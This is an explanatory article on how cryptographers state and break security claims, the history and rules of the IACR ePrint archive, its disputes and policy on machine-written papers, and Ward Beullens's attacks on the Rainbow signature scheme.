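# The IACR ePrint archive and rapid public attacks on new cryptographic proposals

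## How cryptographers state a security claim and what counts as breaking it

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep messages private and genuine even when an attacker can intercept or tamper with them. Cryptographers call a fully specified method a scheme. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat schemes, and the same people often do both. Much of their debate takes place on the Cryptology ePrint Archive (ePrint), the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, where one group posts a scheme and another posts an attack on it, sometimes within days. Such a quick exchange only works if both sides already agree on what the designers claimed and what would disprove it.

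### Keys, signatures and key exchange

Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes an encryption scheme as a pair of algorithms. The sender runs the first on a key and a message to get a ciphertext, and the receiver runs the second on a key and the ciphertext to recover the message. A key is a string of bits. In the older arrangement, both sides hold the same key, so they must share it safely beforehand. In public-key cryptography, each user has a matching pair of keys, a public key that anyone may have and a secret key that the owner keeps. Anyone can encrypt a message to Alice with her public key, but only Alice can decrypt it.

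Public keys have two other uses that matter more here than encrypting messages directly. In a digital signature scheme, Alice uses her secret key to compute a string called a signature from a message, and anyone with her public key can check that the signature matches the message. This is how a phone confirms that a software update comes from the manufacturer. A key-exchange scheme lets two people who share no secret agree on one over a line that others can read. Most recent proposals do this by key encapsulation. Bob runs an algorithm on Alice's public key to get a fresh random key and a ciphertext. He sends her the ciphertext, and she uses her secret key to recover the same fresh key from it. They can then use an ordinary shared-key cipher, which is much faster than public-key encryption.

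Only the keys are secret. Designers publish the algorithms, following Kerckhoffs's principle, named after a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers. A widely used scheme runs on millions of machines, and an attacker can buy one and take it apart to learn the design. Alice can replace a leaked key in a moment, but replacing a leaked design would require new software for everyone. For what follows, the most important reason to publish a design is that outsiders can then examine it for mistakes.

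### What the attacker may do, and what counts as success

Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982 the field consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to find an attack. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined mathematically what it means for encryption to keep a message private. Definitions in their style describe a game, specifying what the adversary may see and ask for and what result counts as a win.

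The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which since 2016 has run a public contest for schemes meant to resist quantum computers, defined its games in advance. For signatures, NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* lets an attacker obtain signatures on up to 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even a meaningless one. For encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and wins by identifying which one it was with noticeably better odds than guessing. The attacker may also request the decryption of any other ciphertexts, up to 2^64 of them.

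No real eavesdropper gets that much help, but cryptographers deliberately assume a strong attacker because a scheme that withstands one also withstands weaker ones, and nobody has to foresee how engineers will use it. Rogaway defends a similarly pessimistic definition for block ciphers, which are widely used in shared-key encryption, largely on the ground that good ciphers seem to meet it and it allows simple proofs about whatever people build from them.

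An attacker can break a scheme in several ways, which differ greatly in severity. The worst is key recovery, in which the attacker computes the secret key from public information and can then sign or decrypt anything its owner could. In a forgery, the attacker produces a valid signature, perhaps on only one useless message, without necessarily learning the key. A distinguishing attack achieves even less, since the attacker only tells apart two things that should look alike, but it still counts as a break. Bellare regards an encryption scheme as broken if somebody can tell whether the encrypted message was 0 or 1, which matters if, for example, the message is a vote.

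One of Rogaway's examples shows how cryptographers put a number on such a success. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. The attacker, a program D, plays one of two games without knowing which: in game 1 it receives outputs of the generator, in game 0 truly random strings. It answers 1 if it believes that it is in game 1. Its advantage is

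Adv(D) = Pr[D answers 1 in game 1] − Pr[D answers 1 in game 0].

An extreme example is a generator that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros. D requests one string and outputs 1 if every bit is zero. It is always correct in game 1 and errs with probability 2^−200 in game 0, so its advantage is 1 − 2^−200, practically 1. The generator is therefore worthless, even though D has not recovered a seed or read a message.

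### The number in the claim

Even against a good generator with a 100-bit seed, a program can try all 2^100 seeds and check whether any of them produces the string it was given. Similarly, an attacker with unlimited time can break any public-key scheme by trying possible secret keys until one fits the public key. Since an attack always exists in these cases, a security claim has to state the resources an attack would need.

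Cryptographers have two ways of measuring the work an attack requires. The asymptotic way treats a scheme as a family with a size n that can grow without limit. The scheme is secure if every attack whose running time is polynomial in n, such as n², has a chance of success that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c. An asymptotic attack shows that the work required grows more slowly with n than people had believed. The asymptotic approach allows clean theorems but can mislead about any particular size. An attack that takes n^20 steps is polynomial and therefore counts as a break, but at n = 256 it needs 2^160 steps, which is impractical. An attack that takes 2^(n/8) steps is exponential, but at n = 256 it needs only 2^32 steps, which take a few seconds on a laptop.

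Cryptographers can state a security claim concretely by fixing a scheme's sizes and counting the computation an attack needs. A parameter set lists the sizes that designers intend people to use, and its security level is the amount of computation they claim any attack needs. Kyber, a key-encapsulation scheme that NIST later chose as a standard, has three parameter sets, which differ mainly in whether a certain matrix is 2×2, 3×3 or 4×4. The larger sets are slower and have higher claimed security levels.

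A break is an attack that wins the game in the security definition, using only the powers the definition allows, and takes less work than the security level the designers stated for that parameter set. A break is practical if somebody can run it and theoretical otherwise.

Suppose the designers of a signature scheme claim that forging a signature takes 2^128 operations with their smallest parameter set. One paper describes a forgery that takes 2^100 operations, and another describes one that takes 2^50. Assume each computer does a billion operations a second.

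| Cost | One computer | A billion computers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^128 (the claim) | about 10^22 years | about 11 trillion years | no break |
| 2^100 | about 40 trillion years | about 40,000 years | a break that nobody can run |
| 2^50 | 13 days | about a millisecond | a practical break |

The first row agrees with IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop*, which states that a billion such machines, running since the beginning of the universe, would not have finished 2^128 operations by now. They would have done roughly a thousandth of the work. Both papers in the example report breaks. The 2^100 attack endangers no user, but it needs 2^28 (about 270 million) times fewer operations than the designers said was possible, so they had misunderstood something about their own scheme. Cryptographers would say that the scheme has lost 28 bits of security. If the designers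 had claimed only 2^96, the same attack would not be a break. Some schemes lose far more than 28 bits. The signature scheme Rainbow claimed 2^128 for its smallest parameter set, which a 2022 attack broke in 53 hours on a laptop.

### What a proof adds

Designers get the number 2^128 from the best attack they know of. A proof is usually part of the reason to believe that no better attack exists, but it is easy to expect too much of it.

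The proof starts from a hardness assumption, the belief that no feasible method solves a certain mathematical problem. A good specimen is learning with errors, the family of problems behind Kyber. Choose a secret list of numbers s. Publish many pairs (a, b), where a is a random list of the same length and

b = ⟨s, a⟩ + e mod q,

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, add a small random error e, and keep the remainder after division by q. The task is to find s. Without the errors this is a system of linear equations, and a computer solves it at once by school algebra. With them, no one has found a fast method, even for a quantum computer. Kyber's public key is a structured version of such a list of pairs, and its secret key plays the part of s.

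A reduction connects the problem to the scheme. Bellare explains it as a wrapper around a hypothetical program P that defeats the scheme. The proof shows how to build a second program around P that solves the hard problem. If no program can solve the problem, then P cannot exist, and the scheme is secure. Cryptanalysts can then concentrate on the problem, which many other schemes may share, instead of the scheme itself.

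The proof shows that breaking the scheme is at least about as hard as solving the problem, but not that the problem itself is hard. For this reason, Bellare finds the usual name, "provable security", somewhat misleading and sometimes prefers "reductionist security". For example, a large quantum computer would factor big numbers quickly. Every reduction from factoring would still be correct, but the schemes that rely on those reductions would no longer be secure. NIST did not require proofs from the entrants to its contest, noting that they generally rest on unproven assumptions, although they can rule out whole classes of attack.

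NP-hardness does not establish that a scheme is secure either. Several of the problems in use are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for many other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly. But NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and a scheme generates only instances of a particular kind, which may be easier. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022) repeat this warning for several families of schemes in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*. MinRank, a problem about combining matrices that matters for Rainbow, is NP-hard in general but takes only polynomial time once the target rank is fixed. For lattice schemes such as Kyber, no one has shown that the versions of the problem that arise in practice are NP-hard.

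Reductions can also be strong or weak, and here the concrete style of counting pays off. The CBC MAC is an old method for attaching a tag to a message, using a block cipher and a shared key, so that the receiver notices tampering. Bellare reports a theorem about it: an attacker who has seen q tagged messages of n blocks each can forge a new tag with probability at most

ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l,

where l is the block length of the cipher and ε measures how far the cipher itself falls short of looking random. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks and messages of a single block, the second term is about one in 5.6 million after 2^20 messages. After 2^32 messages it exceeds 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing any more. As it happens, Preneel and Van Oorschot had found an attack that works after about 2^(l/2) messages, which for this cipher is 2^32. Proof and attack meet, and between them they settle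 how much the method can bear, so long as the cipher is sound.

Every such argument rests on that last condition, which concerns a cipher or a mathematical problem that people trust because they have tried to defeat it and failed. IBM Research says that confidence in an algorithm comes only from many smart researchers looking for weaknesses and finding none. Alagic and colleagues say much the same of the McEliece encryption scheme of 1978, whose standing rests mostly on its long history of surviving attack. Cryptographers still gain trust the way they did before 1982, but definitions and reductions have given them fewer targets to test and made it much clearer what an attack would have to achieve.

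### Where the fault can lie

After a successful attack, sometimes the scheme itself has to change. The textbook example is electronic codebook mode, which encrypts a long message by cutting it into blocks and encrypting each block separately under the same key. Equal blocks give equal ciphertexts, so the pattern of repetitions in the message shows through even if the underlying cipher is excellent. A longer key would not help. Bellare uses the example to show that a sound component does not guarantee a sound scheme.

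In other cases the underlying idea is still usable, but the parameters are too small. Designers then enlarge them, which makes the scheme slower or larger. At the start of the contest's third round, in 2020, the Kyber team increased the random noise in its smallest parameter set, partly at NIST's suggestion, to strengthen it against the best lattice attacks. A scheme that has to grow too much, however, loses any advantage it had over its rivals.

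A security proof can fail without the scheme being broken, either because the reduction contains an error or because it depends on a condition that nobody has established. BIKE, another entrant in the contest, has a decryption procedure that very occasionally fails, and an attacker who can provoke enough failures under the same key can work out the key. Its proof against the stronger kind of attacker therefore holds only if the failure rate is at most 2^−128 for a scheme at the 128-bit level. The designers had estimated the rate, but according to Alagic and colleagues, nobody had found an upper bound for it by 2022. The missing bound removes one reason to expect that BIKE won't be broken, but it is not itself a break.

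Finally, an attack can exploit a flaw in the software or the chip even when the mathematics is sound. The main example is a side-channel attack, in which an attacker infers the secret key by measuring how long a device takes, or how much power it draws, while it handles the key. Programmers respond by writing code whose running time does not depend on the secret, and the scheme itself stays the same. For earlier standards, most of this work came in the decades after standardization. This time NIST asked for it early, received many papers, and concluded that the leading candidates differed little in how hard they were to protect.

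### The NIST post-quantum project

A large quantum computer would break the signatures and key exchanges in common use today, so NIST is running a contest to find replacements. As Alagic and colleagues recount, NIST issued its call in December 2016, received 82 submissions by the deadline a year later, and accepted 69 into a first round, posting every specification online for public comment. It kept 26 for the second round in January 2019 and 15 for the third in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four: Kyber for key exchange, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. Four more went on to a fourth round, including SIKE, a key-exchange scheme that was broken that same month. NIST finalized the first three standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024) and ended this phase in 2025 by selecting a second key-exchange scheme, as reported in its *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*. A separate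 contest for more signature schemes began with 40 candidates, which NIST cut to 14 and then, in May 2026, to nine, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Advances 9 PQC Algorithms for Third Review*; its third round should last about two years. In both contests, entrants have had to place each parameter set in one of five numbered security categories. Category 1 means that any attack must take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit key of AES, the standard block cipher, by exhaustive search. Categories 3 and 5 use 192-bit and 256-bit AES keys instead. Categories 2 and 4 use the computation needed to find two inputs with the same output in a standard hash function, with outputs of 256 and 384 bits respectively.

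NIST chose these comparisons because it distrusted precise counts of "bits of security" for schemes so new, and such counts do depend on the unit. Searching for a 128-bit key means up to 2^128 trials, but each trial takes many elementary steps, and NIST puts the total at about 2^143 logic gates. An attack that takes 2^135 gates would therefore break a category 1 scheme, while one that takes the work of 2^135 key trials would not. Memory is even harder to count. Some attacks on lattice schemes need enormous amounts of it, and cryptographers disagree about how much work to count for reading and writing. By 2022, improved attacks had brought all three of Kyber's parameter sets slightly below their targets if memory access is left out of the count. Alagic and colleagues thought it likely that the sets would still meet their targets under any realistic count of memory access, and NIST went ahead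 with Kyber. When an attack lands within a few bits of the claim, whether it is a break can depend on how the work is counted, but an attack of 2^50 against a claim of 2^128 is a break under any method that anyone would defend.

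## The ePrint archive: its history, its rules and what its editors check

ePrint is a preprint server, which means that authors post papers there before any referee has judged them. It has run since 2000, under rules that go back to a smaller project of the 1990s.

### A library for theorists

In 1996 the cryptography theorist Oded Goldreich opened the Theory of Cryptography Library on a server at MIT. His account, the Weizmann Institute's *The history of the Theory of Cryptography Library*, reproduces the original policy. The library took only theory because its organisers doubted that they could handle everything cryptographers wrote. Within that scope they meant to accept whatever might interest their subscribers, and they wrote, "We hope that we will never have to reject a submission." They planned only to read the abstract and check that the subject fitted.

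Each paper had a page with its abstract, a link to the file and the date it arrived. Authors could send revisions and choose whether to delete older versions, but the dates of all versions stayed on the page. They could also withdraw a paper, which removed the file but left the abstract on the page with their reason for withdrawing it. The organisers foresaw two reasons for withdrawal, the discovery of a fatal flaw or publication in a journal or at a conference. They also accepted unpublished papers from before 1996 and invited authors to state when they had written them, but warned that nobody would check these dates, since the organisers could vouch only for the day a paper arrived.

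The library moved in 1998 to the University of California, San Diego, where Mihir Bellare ran it with Bennet Yee. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) then started ePrint, which was open to all of cryptology, not only theory. Sources differ slightly on when ePrint replaced the library. According to IACR's *Cryptology ePrint Archive* (2000), it had done so by February 2000, although IACR had not yet moved the papers from 1996 to 1999. Goldreich writes that ePrint absorbed the library in 2001. The most likely explanation seems to be that IACR opened ePrint in 2000 and added the old papers in 2001.

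### From submission to number

On Friday 7 August 2026, ePrint received a paper by Ashrujit Ghoshal, Yuval Ishai, Aayush Jain and Nuozhou Sun about Classic McEliece, the modern form of the 1978 McEliece encryption scheme. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) reports that an editor approved it the following Monday. The four had found a way to distinguish the scheme's public keys from random matrices in quasipolynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time. This does not break the scheme, because the method does not tell encrypted messages apart. But ISO, the standards body, had adopted Classic McEliece only that June, and anyone planning to use it would want to see the result at once.

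Under the rules that IACR posted in 2000, any author may submit a paper. The editor checks only that it contains research in cryptology, and scripts handle the rest. No editor therefore had to decide over that weekend whether the algorithm works. The present front page of the Cryptology ePrint Archive adds "some minimal acceptance criteria and publishing conditions", some of which concern form. The first page must carry a title, the authors' names and an address or affiliation. Since 2022, according to the archive's *Licenses* page, authors must also choose a licence when they submit. The licence, which nobody can change afterwards, allows IACR to distribute the paper without transferring the copyright.

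Each approved paper gets a number made up of the year and a running count. In the Cryptology ePrint Archive's *Listing for 2026* (2026), paper 2026/547 proposes a new family of block ciphers called Dialga, 2026/558 attacks four quantum signature schemes, and 2026/624 attacks another cipher, Blink. The same sequence includes surveys, faster implementations and studies of election software. The listing does not show whether experts have checked a paper's results.

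Some authors state the limits of their own claims. One abstract in the Cryptology ePrint Archive's *All papers in 2026* (2026) presents protocols based on Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard. Its authors say they checked their algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and they supply code for the experiments, but they add that the end-to-end security of the applications they propose "remains open". An editor can approve such a paper because it is cryptology, though a conference referee might well send it back and ask for the missing part.

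Authors can post a revision at any time. The newest version becomes the main one, and earlier versions can stay available. Authors can also attach a note saying where the paper later appeared or which newer paper replaces it. An author who discovers a mistake can withdraw the paper, but ePrint always keeps the title and abstract, much as Goldreich's library did. The record therefore still shows that the result was claimed, which is useful to anyone who had cited it. The posted rules do not require authors to withdraw wrong papers. If an author stands by an error, other people have to point it out, as readers have done with several claimed breakthroughs.

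### What the date is good for

In its guidelines for authors, IACR (2014) encourages them to post every conference submission on ePrint "as soon as practically possible", and names "a public priority date" as one benefit. Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever made it public first, and conferences are slow to make work public. TCC, the Theory of Cryptography Conference, closed its 2024 submissions on 20 May, announced its decisions on 27 August and met on 2 December. Its referees had to keep the submissions confidential in the meantime. A team that submitted an attack in May without also posting it publicly would have had no public evidence of its discovery for fourteen weeks, and a rival team that found the same attack in June could have posted it on ePrint and appeared to be first.

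Each posted version of a paper has its own date. If a revision adds a stronger attack two months later, a reader can compare the versions and see when the attack was added. For some purposes only the first posting counts. To decide whether a referee had written a paper with an author too recently to be impartial, the organisers of Eurocrypt 2020 used the date the joint paper was first posted online. They ignored revisions and treated the ePrint, conference and journal versions as a single paper.

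Submissions to IACR's three main conferences, Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt, must not carry the authors' names or reveal who paid for the work, but a referee who searches for the title online may find the same paper on ePrint with the names included. IACR said in 2014 that anonymity is for referees who would rather not know who wrote a paper, and that they can choose not to look. Asiacrypt 2024's *Instructions for Authors* still require an anonymous submission and allow a named copy on ePrint or on arXiv, the much larger preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. This puts authors without a reputation at a disadvantage, because anonymity no longer protects them from a referee who does look and who thinks less of a paper from an unknown university.

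The cryptographer Ran Canetti had suggested a way to establish a submission's date without showing referees the authors' names. According to board minutes from IACR (2013), he proposed requiring authors to post each submission on ePrint when they sent it to the conference, for example anonymously and under embargo, with their names added on publication. But an embargo would also have kept the paper from other readers who might find a mistake in it. The following year's guidelines encourage early posting but do not require it.

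### arXiv, conferences and how much anybody checks

Like ePrint's editors, arXiv's don't check papers for correctness, but they have stricter controls on who may post. First-time contributors need an endorsement from an established author, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports, and volunteer moderators look over submissions. ePrint's editors check the paper rather than the person submitting it, so someone with no contacts in the field can post an attack there as easily as a professor can.

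Conference referees check papers much more thoroughly than ePrint's editors do, but they don't necessarily read everything. In 2024, TCC's reviewers did not have to read past the fifteenth page in the usual format, and full proofs in cryptography often come after that. In May 2025, members of that year's Crypto program committee complained that some submissions were too long to review thoroughly before the deadline. The IACR's board discussed the problem that month but could not agree, according to its minutes (IACR, 2025). Some members wanted referees to verify everything, while others wanted quick decisions and would leave deeper analysis to journals. Bart Preneel, a former IACR president, proposed that conferences publish only the part that referees had reviewed.

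The same board had a similar disagreement in 2013, when it debated whether authors should have to publish full proofs. Kevin McCurley, who runs the association's databases, found it baffling that a theorem could be published without its proof. Shai Halevi replied that the field was lively largely because authors could publish sketches "without instantly weeding out all mistakes". He doubted that full proofs would make the work more rigorous, since their authors would already be convinced, and he wondered who would want to review them. The board also noted that cryptanalysts did not have to submit their programs. Preneel said more of them were choosing to publish their tools, at least at the workshop on symmetric encryption, but that some attacks need too much computation for anyone to run.

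Acceptance at a conference means that several experts have read a paper and thought it worth presenting, while an ePrint number does not. Neither means that anyone has checked every line. A cryptographer who intends to rely on a result will usually want to know who has tried to refute it since it appeared.

### Two disputes about who gets in

Even a check this light leaves room for argument, because an editor has to decide what counts as research. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has designed several widely used schemes, has been the archive's most persistent critic and calls its editors "censors". Bernstein (2016) records a Twitter exchange from May of that year with Anna Lysyanskaya, who has served on IACR's board. Ben Adida had proposed that the archive publish a clear policy. Lysyanskaya answered that it had always had one, that 95% of submissions got in, and that a submission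 "just needs to look like a research paper". Nikita Borisov objected that this left a lot to interpretation, and that an editor could fault almost any paper that the Crypto conference had rejected. Lysyanskaya agreed that editors interpret the rules as best they can, but denied Bernstein's claim that they make up sinister new ones. Bernstein replied that he and others had collected many quotations from the editors that were "totally out of whack with posted rules".

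Neither proved much, because Lysyanskaya gave no source for her figure and Bernstein quoted nothing from his collection in the exchange. If her figure was right, editors were rejecting about one submission in twenty, and the two sides could still disagree about whether those rejections were justified.

The second dispute is better documented and concerned a reply to another paper. Researchers had announced a distinguisher for the smallest parameter set of Classic McEliece that needed 2^529 operations. Standard attacks break the scheme with about 2^150 bit operations, according to Bernstein (2025), which is a tiny fraction of the computation the distinguisher needs. The Classic McEliece Team wrote a reply, "Notes on a recent claim that a mceliece348864 distinguisher uses only 2^529 operations", which it signed collectively, without individual names, and sent to ePrint on 9 April 2025.

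A week later it was still not online. Bernstein pointed to two earlier papers on the archive with collective authors, the ZUC Design Team (2021) and the DFINITY Team (2022), and to IACR's promise to accept papers from "any author". By his account of 18 April, the editors answered that organisational authors violated the policy and that the earlier cases must have been mistakes. Bernstein asked where he could read that policy and got no answer. He also complained that one of the editors belonged to the team behind FrodoKEM, another key-encapsulation scheme, and could not have handled his submissions to an IACR conference. That is one side's account, and the editors' stated reason had nothing to do with which scheme the paper defended.

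The minutes of the IACR board's meeting on 24 April (IACR, 2025) describe a recent submission under a collective name, which the editors had rejected with an invitation to add the authors' names. The minutes do not identify the paper, but the timing and description fit the McEliece reply. The board voted unanimously to reaffirm the existing policy, which already barred anonymous submissions and required "author name(s)". In a second unanimous vote, it declared that these must be the names of identifiable human individuals and that the complete list must start on the first page. It also advised the editors to contact authors whose older papers broke the rule, invite them to add names, and withdraw the papers if they did not.

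Bernstein was not persuaded. He wrote the next day that organisations sign documents all the time, and gave as an example a petition page by the "IACR board of directors". On 5 May he noted that a speaker at Eurocrypt, an IACR conference, was presenting the 2^529 distinguisher that day while the IACR's own archive was still refusing the reply to it.

He had a point about the wording. If "author name(s)" had plainly excluded teams, the board would not have needed a second vote, and the editors would probably have stopped the ZUC and DFINITY papers. But the team could have ended the dispute by adding a list of names. Despite the refusal, the public could read the reply on the team's website by 17 April, but it had no ePrint number and was not in the list that other cryptographers read. Cryptographers answer each other within days, so a reply delayed by several weeks can reach them after they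 have made up their minds.

### Machine-written papers

Editors now apply these rules to far more papers. The ZUC team's paper was number 1439 of 2021. In 2026 the archive had 648 papers by early April and 2,668 by October, which is about seven a day at the start of the year and roughly ten a day since. At the later rate, the archive adds more papers in a month than Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt together accepted in 2025, when Eurocrypt took a record 123 and Asiacrypt took 144. Language models may not account for all of this growth, because IACR's conferences were also receiving more submissions. The archive's counts exclude papers that the editors rejected.

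By the spring of 2025 the editors had asked IACR for a policy on generative AI, and the board discussed it on 4 May. Preneel said his university permits AI tools for spelling and phrasing and requires researchers to document any other use. Bo-Yin Yang worried about whole sections that looked machine-written, with no acknowledgement. Peter Schwabe said that such text was getting harder to detect, but that the association needed a policy even if it could hardly enforce one. Michel Abdalla, the president, agreed to draft the policy.

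Five months later the problem had grown. The editors had rejected half of the most recent round of submissions to ePrint because AI had produced them, according to the minutes for 9 October (IACR, 2025). One round may be a small batch and doesn't give a yearly rate, but half is far above the one in twenty that Lysyanskaya's figure implied in 2016. The editors were also spending longer on each decision, because they could no longer recognise such papers at a glance.

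The board discussed several remedies. Authors could disclose any use of AI beyond style and grammar. They could also take full responsibility for every part of a submission, including machine-written parts, and confirm that they understood all of it. Other archives already refuse to list an AI system as an author. The board's vote of April 2025 has the same effect on ePrint, though the board took it for another reason.

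Another possibility was to require endorsement, as arXiv does. This would probably keep out a lot of rubbish, but it would change the archive more than the other remedies. An unknown student with a working attack would first have to find an established cryptographer to vouch for it, and the obvious experts to ask might be the scheme's designers. The board also considered a separate channel for AI-generated papers, where people could experiment without swamping the main archive. This would keep access open to everyone, but somebody would still have to decide which papers belonged in the channel, because the authors who cause the trouble are the least likely to declare their use of AI.

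The board concluded that any policy should require human accountability, and that rules about a paper's quality are easier to enforce than rules about its origin. This is sensible, but rejecting a paper because it is poor conflicts with the archive's founding rule that nobody referees for quality. Cryptographers also use AI tools to look for real attacks, so a ban on all machine-written text could exclude correct results as well as nonsense.

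arXiv went further in 2026. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported in May that it would ban scientists for a year if their papers contained invented references or other obvious machine output. A section chair has to confirm each ban, and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold was "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". His examples include citations of papers that do not exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. A rule like that punishes authors who did not read their own paper. It does little about a fluent paper with genuine references and a false theorem, which is the kind that takes an ePrint editor the most time.

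The October meeting also discussed ePrint's block on crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, which a member of the association had complained about by email. The block prevents people from giving an AI tool a link to a paper and asking for a summary, and it keeps the field's main source out of the data companies use to train AI models. Anyone can get round it for a single paper by uploading the file, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants a survey of everything posted on a subject in the past year.

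Board members objected that authors had posted their work without expecting companies to train on it, and that ePrint exists to serve cryptologists, not AI developers. Some feared that models trained on the archive would produce fake papers that were even harder to spot, if only because the models would have learned the style. The archive could not admit only research crawlers, because nobody can verify the purpose a crawler's operator declares. Contracts with particular companies would have given the archive some control, but the board did not favour them. Most members were uncomfortable with opening access because they could not take the papers back once companies had copied them. The board left the block in place for the time being and formed a committee of Abdalla, McCurley and Mayank Varia to study the question.

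## The attack on the Rainbow signature scheme, February 2022

When NIST's contest entered its third round in July 2020, the signature finalists were Dilithium, Falcon and Rainbow. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had proposed Rainbow in 2005, so by then cryptanalysts had had fifteen years to attack it. On 25 February 2022, Ward Beullens posted a paper on ePrint showing how to compute a Rainbow secret key on a laptop over a weekend. His attack is mostly linear algebra, but it depends on how Rainbow hides its secret.

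### Oil and Vinegar

Ding and Schmidt based Rainbow on Oil and Vinegar, a signature scheme Jacques Patarin proposed in 1997. Alice's public key is a list of m quadratic polynomials in n variables. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with q elements in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. To sign a message, Alice hashes it into m target values and finds n numbers at which her polynomials take those values. These n numbers are the signature, and anyone can check them by plugging them into the polynomials. A forger would have to solve m quadratic equations at once. That problem is NP-hard, and cryptographers believe it is also hard on average, even for a quantum computer.

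Alice can solve the equations because she chose polynomials that all equal zero on a secret subspace, which is a line or plane through the origin or the equivalent in more dimensions. A toy version has one polynomial in two variables, with arithmetic modulo 7:

p(u, w) = 4u² + 6uw + 3w².

Alice's secret is that p is zero at (5, 1) and at every multiple of it. Suppose her message hashes to 1. She picks any starting point, say (1, 0), and adds an unknown multiple k of the secret vector:

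p(1 + 5k, k) = 4 + 46k + 133k² = 4 + 4k mod 7.

The k² term vanishes because its coefficient, p(5, 1), is zero modulo 7. That leaves the linear equation 4 + 4k = 1, so k = 1. Her signature is therefore (6, 1), and indeed p(6, 1) = 183, which is 1 modulo 7. Someone who doesn't know the secret vector has to solve a quadratic equation instead, which is easy here but not with dozens of equations and variables.

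Beullens, in *Improved cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow*, writes the general version as

P(v + o) = P(v) + P(o) + P′(v, o).

P denotes the m polynomials together, v is the starting point (the vinegar), and o is a vector in the secret subspace O (the oil). P′ is the cross term, which corresponds to 2xy in (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy and is linear in o. Alice knows P(v), and P(o) is zero, so she has m linear equations in m unknowns. About one time in q, these equations have no unique solution, and she picks another v.

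Patarin set n = 2m, and Aviad Kipnis and Adi Shamir soon found a polynomial-time attack that recovers the secret subspace. The work it requires grows roughly as q^(n−2m), so the attack quickly becomes infeasible as n increases beyond 2m. Since 1999 cryptographers have therefore used Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which makes n larger than 2m. Cautious parameter choices set n to 3m or 4m, and more aggressive ones set it to about 2.35m. UOV has short signatures but very large public keys, because each polynomial has a coefficient for every pair of variables.

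### Rainbow's second layer

Ding and Schmidt stacked one Oil and Vinegar scheme on another so that they could use fewer variables. In Beullens's description, a Rainbow secret key consists of three subspaces. O1 has dimension m, and O2 is a smaller subspace inside it. W lies among the possible outputs and has the same dimension as O2. The public polynomials have three properties:

- P is zero on O2.
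- P sends every vector in O1 into W.
- For every vector x and every o in O2, the cross term P′(x, o) lies in W.

Alice signs in two steps, both of which require solving only linear equations. She first uses O1 to find a vector whose output is correct except for an error in W. Then she adds a vector from O2 to cancel the error.

Rainbow's smallest parameter set in the contest's second round, for security category 1, had q = 16, n = 96 variables, m = 64 equations and a 32-dimensional O2. It had only one and a half times as many variables as equations, while a plain Oil and Vinegar scheme needs more than twice as many. Anyone who finds O2 can remove the outer layer, which leaves 32 equations in 64 variables. Kipnis and Shamir had broken Oil and Vinegar with this ratio in the 1990s, so Rainbow's security depended on keeping O2 secret.

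### Attacks before 2022

Ding and Schmidt knew in 2005 that an attacker could try to find the secret through MinRank, the problem of combining given matrices into one of unusually low rank, meaning one with unusually few independent rows. Other cryptanalysts found more attacks in the following years. Ding worked on one of the last, Rainbow Band Separation, in 2008, and no new attack appeared for twelve years after that.

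The contest revived interest, and during its second round Magali Bardet and colleagues found a much faster way to solve MinRank by turning the rank condition into a large, sparse system of equations. This made the old MinRank attack on Rainbow much faster, though still too slow to threaten the proposed parameters. Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone then showed that the Rainbow Band Separation attack takes less computation than people had thought. In response, the Rainbow team raised the number of variables in the smallest parameter set from 96 to 100 for the third round.

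Beullens, then at KU Leuven, posted two more attacks on 26 October 2020. The more powerful one uses the third property of the key. For a vector o in O2, the cross terms with the n basis vectors form the rows of a matrix. Every row lies in W, so the rank is at most 32 in the smallest parameter set, whereas a random matrix of that shape would almost certainly have rank 64. The attacker doesn't know o, but can compute n matrices from the public key, one for each coordinate, and some linear combination of them must have this low rank. Solving that MinRank problem with Bardet's method reveals o. Beullens estimated that the attack reduced the security of the three third-round parameter sets by 20, 40 and 55 bits. Breaking the smallest would then take 2^127 gates, far fewer than the 2^143 that NIST required.

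### The argument about memory

The Rainbow team had already reviewed a draft of the paper when Beullens (2020) announced the attacks on NIST's public forum in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*. Bo-Yin Yang replied for the team about four hours later. He agreed that the attacks were "fundamentally correct" and promised a full response with new parameters.

The Rainbow Team's *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (2020) appeared on 22 December without new parameters. It accepts the attacks but argues that they need more computation than Beullens had estimated. He had counted about 40 gates for each multiplication in the 16-element field and none for fetching numbers from memory. The team counted memory access too, using an estimate that another entrant, NTRU Prime, had based on Intel's figures for the energy needed to multiply numbers and to move them across a chip. By that estimate, reading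 one bit from a memory of N bits is equivalent to √N/32 bit operations. The attack needs an enormous memory, so each multiplication would take about a billion gates instead of 40. That put the attack on the smallest parameter set at 2^152 gates, nine bits above NIST's target, and the two larger sets also met their targets.

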